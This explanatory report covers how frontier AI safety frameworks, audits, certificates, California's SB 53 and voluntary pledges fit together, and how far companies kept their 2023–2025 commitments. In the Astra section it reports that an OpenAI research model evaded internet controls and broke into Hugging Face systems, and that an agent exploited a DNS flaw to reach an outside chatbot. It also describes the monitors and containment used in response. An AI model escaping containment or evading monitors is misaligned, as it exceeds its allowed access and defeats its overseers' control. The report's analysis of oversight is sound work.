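# How voluntary AI safety frameworks, certification and law fit together

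## What safety frameworks, audits and certificates are

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023. Other arrangements have since developed around them: pledges to governments, tests by outside specialists, certificates for meeting published standards, and statutes that turn some of the earlier promises into legal duties. "Audited", "certified" and "compliant" mean different things, though people often use them loosely. A company can make a promise that nobody checks, an outsider can check something that no law covers, and a state can enforce a legal duty without inspecting the company.

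All of this concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which are commonly defined by either performance or computing power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, uses performance because risk depends on what a model can do. It counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests. Lawmakers tend to use the computing power spent on training. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Computing power is a less direct guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts and so know whether the law will apply.

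### One developer, six steps

Tarnfield, an invented frontier developer, has its headquarters in California, a few billion dollars in yearly revenue and a new model almost ready for release.

Tarnfield's own staff start by running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. To check whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, they might ask it biology questions and compare its answers with those of experts. They might also run an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get on a task with and without the model's help. Tarnfield's employees choose the questions, run the trial and read the results. Outsiders see only what the company decides to put in its system card, the report that developers usually publish alongside a model. If the results are alarming, Tarnfield's managers decide what to do.

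Next Tarnfield publishes a safety framework, defining in advance what it will treat as "alarming." Companies usually do this with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds, as the evaluation organization METR quoted it in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), was a model's ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR found twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and all twelve allowed for later changes to the framework. Outsiders can now compare Tarnfield's conduct with its framework, but Tarnfield chose the threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it, and can change it.

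Tarnfield next signs a pledge, or voluntary commitment, together with several competitors and a government. This is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Officials helped write the text, so the criteria are no longer entirely Tarnfield's own, but it may be nobody's job to check whether the company meets them. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the White House commitments of July 2023. It did see one legal risk for the signatories. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has sometimes treated a company's broken public promise as one. A pledge can therefore have legal consequences even if its text provides for none, though the FTC has to decide to bring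 a case.

Tarnfield now hires an auditor. Brundage and colleagues distinguish auditing from verification and assessment. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, for instance that a training run used as much computing power as the company reported. Assessment covers any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. Their version for frontier developers also requires deep access to non-public information. When they wrote, in January 2026, most outside assessments instead relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that gave assessors more access did so under individually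 negotiated contracts, and could substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor published.

The meaning of a clean report therefore depends on what Tarnfield asks the auditor to do. If the auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework can get a clean report. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims. They also use a term from financial auditing, the expectations gap, for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the narrower job the auditor accepted. Tarnfield's board may read the full report while everyone else gets a redacted summary. If the report is bad, Tarnfield has no duty to act on it unless a contract or statute creates one. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht,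 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools Bogen lists include measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about a failed check, and an obligation to fix what the testers found.

A certificate is narrower and more formal. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. These requirements normally come from a published standard, which Tarnfield did not write and cannot change. ISO publishes such standards but does not issue certificates. Separate certification bodies, most of them private firms, issue them, and ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that the certification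 body whose name is on a certificate is responsible for it. If the standard covers a company's management system, the certifier carries out an initial audit and then regular ones, according to *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* by DNV, which is itself a certifier. Audits and certificates are easy to confuse because an audit often leads to a certificate, but many audits end only in a report with findings and recommendations.

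Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces an extract from the international vocabulary for this field, under which a statement of conformity "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". In the same vocabulary, "certification" can come only from a third party, and a company's statement about itself is a declaration. Tarnfield's announcement that its model meets Tarnfield's framework is therefore a declaration, however careful the testing.

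Accreditation is formal recognition, by another independent body, that a certification body is competent and works to international standards. It is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that an unaccredited certifier may still be reputable, so a careful customer of Tarnfield's would ask which standard the certificate refers to and who, if anyone, accredited the firm that issued it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging the field to create an accreditation program for auditors of frontier developers. Avani Desai took up the same problem after the White House accord of September 2026, under the line "Who audits the AI auditors?", in *Schellman CEO* (2026). The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from the answer.

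Last, Tarnfield falls under a statute. Unlike everything above, a statute applies whether or not the company consents. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must publish a safety framework and comply with it or face a civil penalty. The developer still picks its own thresholds. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 before they passed the bill.

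The table puts the six steps side by side.

| What Tarnfield does | Who sets the criteria | Who checks | Who sees the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests its model | Tarnfield | Its own staff | Tarnfield; the public sees what it publishes | Whatever its managers decide |
| Publishes a safety framework | Tarnfield | Tarnfield, sometimes with outside help | The public sees the framework and perhaps a summary of results | The safeguards or halt that the framework prescribes, unless Tarnfield revises it |
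| Signs a pledge | The companies and a government | Often nobody in particular | The public sees the text, less often any record of compliance | Bad publicity; possibly an FTC case |
| Hires an auditor | Tarnfield and the auditor, by contract | The auditor | Tarnfield in full; others if the contract allows | Recommendations, and pressure from the board or customers |
| Obtains a certificate | A standards body | A certification body, accredited or not | Customers see the certificate, seldom the audit behind it | No certificate, or the loss of one |
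| Falls under SB 53 | The legislature sets the duties, Tarnfield the thresholds | The state, with no routine audit | The public sees the framework and model reports; the state receives incident reports in confidence | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation, if the Attorney General sues |

In the table, more independent checks do not always come with stronger enforcement. The auditor and the certifier examine Tarnfield more closely than any other outsider, but neither can fine it. The Attorney General can seek a fine, but has an auditor's report to start from only if Tarnfield commissioned one.

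### A model, an organization, a claim

Every certificate applies to something specific, which the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), calls the "object". The object can be a product, process, system, claim or organization, among other things. Three kinds of object matter for a company like Tarnfield.

A certificate can cover a model, meaning a specific trained version, which a certifier might test against a stated limit, such as a maximum score on a set of questions about dangerous biology. It can also cover an organization's management system, meaning the policies, job roles and records it uses to handle risk. To certify Tarnfield's management system, an auditor checks whether the company has put someone in charge of risk, reviews its decisions and has the paperwork. The auditor does not need to test a model. Finally, a certificate can cover a claim about a deployed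 product, for instance that Tarnfield's customer service assistant will not give one customer's account details to another. Such a claim covers the model together with its instructions, its filters and the databases it can reach, as they were on the day of the test.

A pass on any one of these is weak evidence about the other two. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining a part of something, or a simplified version of it, and drawing a conclusion about the whole. Tarnfield could make this error in several ways. Its model might pass a biology test on its own but be able to do more in a product that connects it to web search and laboratory software. Its customer service assistant might be safe only because of a filter, which is no help if a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs the model without the filter. Its management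 system might be in excellent order while staff apply a threshold that is far too high. Tests of public products also reveal little about a stronger model that Tarnfield uses only in-house, and Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise from models that never reach an outside user.

The three are partly connected, since a test result deserves more trust when it comes from a company that keeps good records. But even a sound finding about the right object can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to come with explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A standard for a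 kitchen appliance can stay useful for years, but nobody has much experience of certifying a product that its maker changes every few weeks.

### From the 2023 commitments to December 2026

Since 2023 part of the industry has moved from describing its own practices toward letting outsiders examine them. Most of this outside checking is assessment and not yet certification, which would require a published standard and a body willing to attest that it had been met. One example is the September 2026 accord, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described as a continuation of self-regulation, with independent audits as one of its main elements. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets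 deadline for external auditor*. The standards in the quoted passages are the companies' own "minimum internal standards". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including internal and external adversarial testing, as DWT reported.
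- September 2023: The first company safety framework appears.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks; by METR's count, four more join later.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- December 2025: Twelve companies have published frameworks.
- January 2026: Brundage and colleagues propose graded levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers.
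- July 2026: Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, calls for a US-led standards body to test frontier models.
- September 2026: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are discussing such a body, Rubio-Licht reports, and OpenAI backs a House bill to require outside evaluators inside frontier developers.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord.
- 3 December 2026: The six agree to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee's compliance review by 31 January 2027.

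## How developers' own safety frameworks work and change

In a safety framework, a company promises that if a model proves dangerous in a certain way, the company will have certain safeguards in place before it trains the model further, uses it in-house or releases it. Companies also change these frameworks often. Anthropic issued seven new versions of its framework between March 2025 and July 2026, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its own.

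### From a list of dangers to a release decision

Each framework starts with a list of dangers, which differs from company to company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists four: AI that helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps expert teams devise new ones, AI that could sabotage the organization relying on it, and AI that automates research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation of people's beliefs to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model with exceptional hacking skills therefore crosses a threshold at OpenAI, but Anthropic's July policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic was working on new benchmarks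 for cyber capabilities in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Each danger needs a threshold. OpenAI uses two levels: High, for abilities that make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical, for abilities that open new ones. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. This threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

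Developers differ in how they test whether a model is near a threshold. Since October 2024, Anthropic has not committed to particular tests. It must instead argue from whatever evidence it gathers that a model is far enough from a threshold, because it believes tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that xAI and the smaller developer Magic, unlike most others, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, for instance, a model must answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of forbidden questions. Anyone who has the questions can repeat that test, but passing it is weak evidence of safety if the questions represent the danger poorly.

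If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to protect it accordingly. For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include programs called classifiers that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and measures against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI defines its requirement by outcome, saying that the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

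Executives normally make the decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks other developers already create.

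The frameworks differ most over what happens if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI holds back a model that reaches High until its safeguards are ready, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind allows general release only after an internal body accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. In its framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not bring the risk down. The word "uniquely" excludes models that give attackers only help they could get elsewhere. In an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to deploy a model only if it was well below the threshold or the required safeguards were in place, with interim measures to cover any delay, but it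 has since changed that promise.

### Narrower promises

Companies have made their frameworks more conditional in several ways. The most contested is making safeguards depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not add meaningfully to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework has a looser version, under which the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

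The same OpenAI revision replaced a simpler release rule. In the 2023 beta version, OpenAI scored each category of risk and would release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI can release a model with High capability if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The old rule also relied on OpenAI's scoring, but it produced a score that people could compare with the release decision.

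Anthropic's changes in 2025 were smaller. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, because it said dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it excluded "sophisticated insiders", such as a skilled employee bent on theft, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through a stolen copy. That may well be right, but outsiders will find it hard to rely on a standard that a company loosens shortly before it first has to meet it.

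The larger change came on 24 February 2026, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic describes its earlier policy as a promise to make its own models acceptably safe whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

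Anthropic's recommendations for AI developers can differ greatly from its own plans. For AI that helps devise new biological weapons, it recommends that developers defend themselves even against well-funded attackers, which would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the second highest of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard to a wider set of uses, and to advise policymakers on early detection.

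Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original policy if it had intended one all along. They also rejected the claim that the old policy had been vague about when Anthropic would pause. Axios wrote that Anthropic had "dialed back" the language of its pause commitment.

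Anthropic and its critics are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic is addressing whether a lone pause would make the world safer, and it could be right about that. The critics question how much a promise means if the company can change it once keeping it looks burdensome. The earlier unconditional promise was valuable partly because nobody had to trust Anthropic's assessment of its competitors, which people must do under the new policy.

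Anthropic's remaining promise to pause is in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will also delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic does not promise a delay there if rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. This case is easy to imagine, and it is the one Anthropic's argument is about. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

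Much therefore depends on the term "highly capable", which means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

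Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools speed up research a great deal but other things slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a level trend is some evidence that this has not begun. The revision also affects the promises to delay and one of the duties to seek outside review, because the same threshold triggers them. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out an earlier version of the threshold with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked.

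### Astra and OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's cyber threshold had its first serious test in early July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, an unreleased research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

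On 7 August, after internal evaluations, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a different model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Because the Critical level calls for safeguards during development, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, making it the first model OpenAI had placed there. With the right tools and access, Astra could discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

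OpenAI then set out the stronger safeguards it would use when releasing the model. By 17 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a released version, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the best models available. A model that reaches Critical can therefore still be released, but it needs more protection, and OpenAI judges how much is enough. The framework did some good here because OpenAI acted before it was certain, but by then the model was already running on its computers.

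OpenAI described the wider measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads, while other research had resumed under new controls. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's response with Anthropic's argument that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehavior that might call for such a pause.

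OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Together they use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that the investigators partly rely on the model's written reasoning, which research by Anthropic and others has found to be an imperfect guide to a model's real motives. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had designed its training to reduce this risk.

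An incident soon tested the new rules. On 20 September an agent working on a training task found a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's account, that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. If this counted as one of the most serious alerts, the August rule called for a pause much sooner. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) described this as a sign that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face break-in had been insufficient.

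OpenAI chose to make both pauses, and both were costly. The Critical threshold explains the restrictions on Astra, but the 2025 framework has little on how to stop a model from escaping a training environment. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described models as reaching thresholds that OpenAI had only imagined in a document dating mostly from 2023. It is less clear who at OpenAI is now responsible for the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

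The replacement is being developed around safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected abilities appear as models grow and make a safety case hard to complete. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

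OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and if the evidence falls short OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. During research OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. It trains frontier models without internet access, and a central control system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff then use the model outside containment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. From that point OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behavior, along with filters and monitoring.

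The new framework gives much more weight than the 2025 one to the period before release, which is when both escapes happened. Anthropic's risk reports, too, now have to cover some models that only its staff use. Safety cases also bring a new difficulty. Anyone with access can check whether the controls on a required list are in place, even if the list itself is wrong, but someone has to judge whether a safety case's argument is adequate. Anthropic, which has also moved toward safety cases, admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now the developers decide, although OpenAI announced a first group of embedded outside assessors in November.

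### What an outsider can check

Some provisions are exact enough for outsiders to check using published documents. Others are exact, but only insiders can see whether the company follows them, and many depend on the company's judgment.

| Provision | Exact? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Yes | Yes, from the dates |
| Anthropic publishes changes to its policy by the day they take effect, with a log | Yes | Yes |
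| xAI's model answers fewer than one in twenty forbidden questions | Yes | Only with the same questions |
| At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full Risk Report | Yes | Only with inside information |
| OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds | Yes | Only with access to its systems |
| Anthropic's threshold for automated research | Partly | Hardly, since it rests on estimates of what caused progress |
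| OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk | No | Only by second-guessing OpenAI |
| Anthropic's "strong argument" that it has contained a catastrophic risk | No | Only by second-guessing Anthropic |

Outsiders cannot check most of the provisions that determine whether a developer goes ahead with a dangerous model, and the provisions they can check mostly concern paperwork. This is partly a result of experience. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests could not establish the safety margin it had promised. It reported both lapses itself, then doubled the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Its reasons were sensible, since a rushed test may be worse than a late one, but a poor estimate is harder for outsiders to detect than a missed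 deadline.

Outside review is only a partial check. About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. It must also seek a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the omissions are serious enough to require a review. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request a review in other cases.

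Anthropic and OpenAI both address some legal duties outside their voluntary frameworks. Anthropic uses separate documents for requirements that go beyond its policy, and OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that fall under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act.

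## How well companies kept their promises of 2023 to 2025

Besides writing their own frameworks, AI companies have made joint promises to governments. Twenty-six companies signed the commitments that the White House announced in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Britain and South Korea announced in Seoul in May 2024, or both. The leading American developers have published evidence that they did most of what they promised the White House. Several other signatories have published little, and as of June 2026 at least two had not published a document they had promised for February 2025.

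### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first of these promises in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists their eight commitments. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

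The commitments took effect immediately, and the companies meant to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no deadlines, penalties or procedure for checking compliance. Commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a literal reading, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its best rival's without having to red-team it or publish a report on it.

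Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compared each new model with the company's own best model instead of the industry's, which brought in companies well behind the leaders. It also softened some duties. Red-teamers had to look at biological or cyber risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

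The Seoul commitments were more exact. Nine of the first sixteen signatories, listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had already signed at the White House. The others were xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

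Each of the original signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and people inside or outside the company had to be able to tell whether a model had crossed one. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk back below the threshold, but again there was no penalty for breaking these promises.

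### Scoring the White House pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the pledge. They answered the questions for all sixteen signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the phrase described.

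The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single answer separates OpenAI from Anthropic. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap. They suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the pledge.

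The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, only because Palantir gets zero in the first and full marks in the second. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point. These scores are hard to interpret, because the companies promised to protect their weights, not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Still, at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points available, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

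Public reporting is a fairer test because it is the only commitment under which companies agreed to publish information about their models. All sixteen had described what their main model could do, which also helps them market it. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven build few models of their own, and the pledge may not have required much of them, but it explicitly called for safety evaluations.

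Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Among the eight companies that make them, the average was 84%. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

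Vague promises are also easy to keep. The companies committed "generally" to "protecting children". Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, since the pledge gave them no basis for demanding more. Meta received the point for working with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting images of abuse there. The vagueness also made scoring harder. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of answers before the team settled their disagreements, compared with about half if they had answered at random.

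A company's disclosures depend on what it promised to disclose. OpenAI came first in this study, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave it no points for disclosing basic facts about its models, such as size and architecture. OpenAI had not promised the White House that it would disclose those facts.

The companies judged themselves more favorably. Meta considered that its publications about its models' abilities and limits met the commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for these because they were looking for information beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify whether they covered its AI systems. In November 2024, Miller reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that companies said they were working to fulfill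 the pledges, while former employees and board members were warning lawmakers.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. The G7 has had a similar voluntary scheme since February 2025, in which AI developers answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had taken part. Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, had not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

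### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul deadline is easier to check, because a company either published a framework or did not. By mid-March 2025, about a month after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories, counting a draft from xAI. Some of the ten may have been a few days or weeks late. Of the other six, IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. Among the four companies that joined in February, Nvidia and Magic had frameworks, while MiniMax and 01.AI did not.

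The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also looked at the content and was harsher. It reported on 19 February that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise. None of the companies without a framework published one later that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same twelve companies in December 2025 as in March.

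The individual cases differ:

- **xAI was late.** Its February draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development" and did not explain how xAI would choose or apply safeguards. xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for a final version and missed it, as Dataconomy reported from The Midas Project's findings. A fuller framework followed in August. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release.
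- **Mistral had published no framework by June 2026**, sixteen months after the deadline. It did not answer the institute's survey. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator may have a document that the public cannot see. The Seoul promise was to publish one.
- **Z.ai had published none either**, although it did answer the survey. The institute credits it with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. Z.ai's approach to the most extreme risks is to defer to government guidance, which the institute's report describes as "complete passivity".
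- **Three developers were slow to give access.** At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

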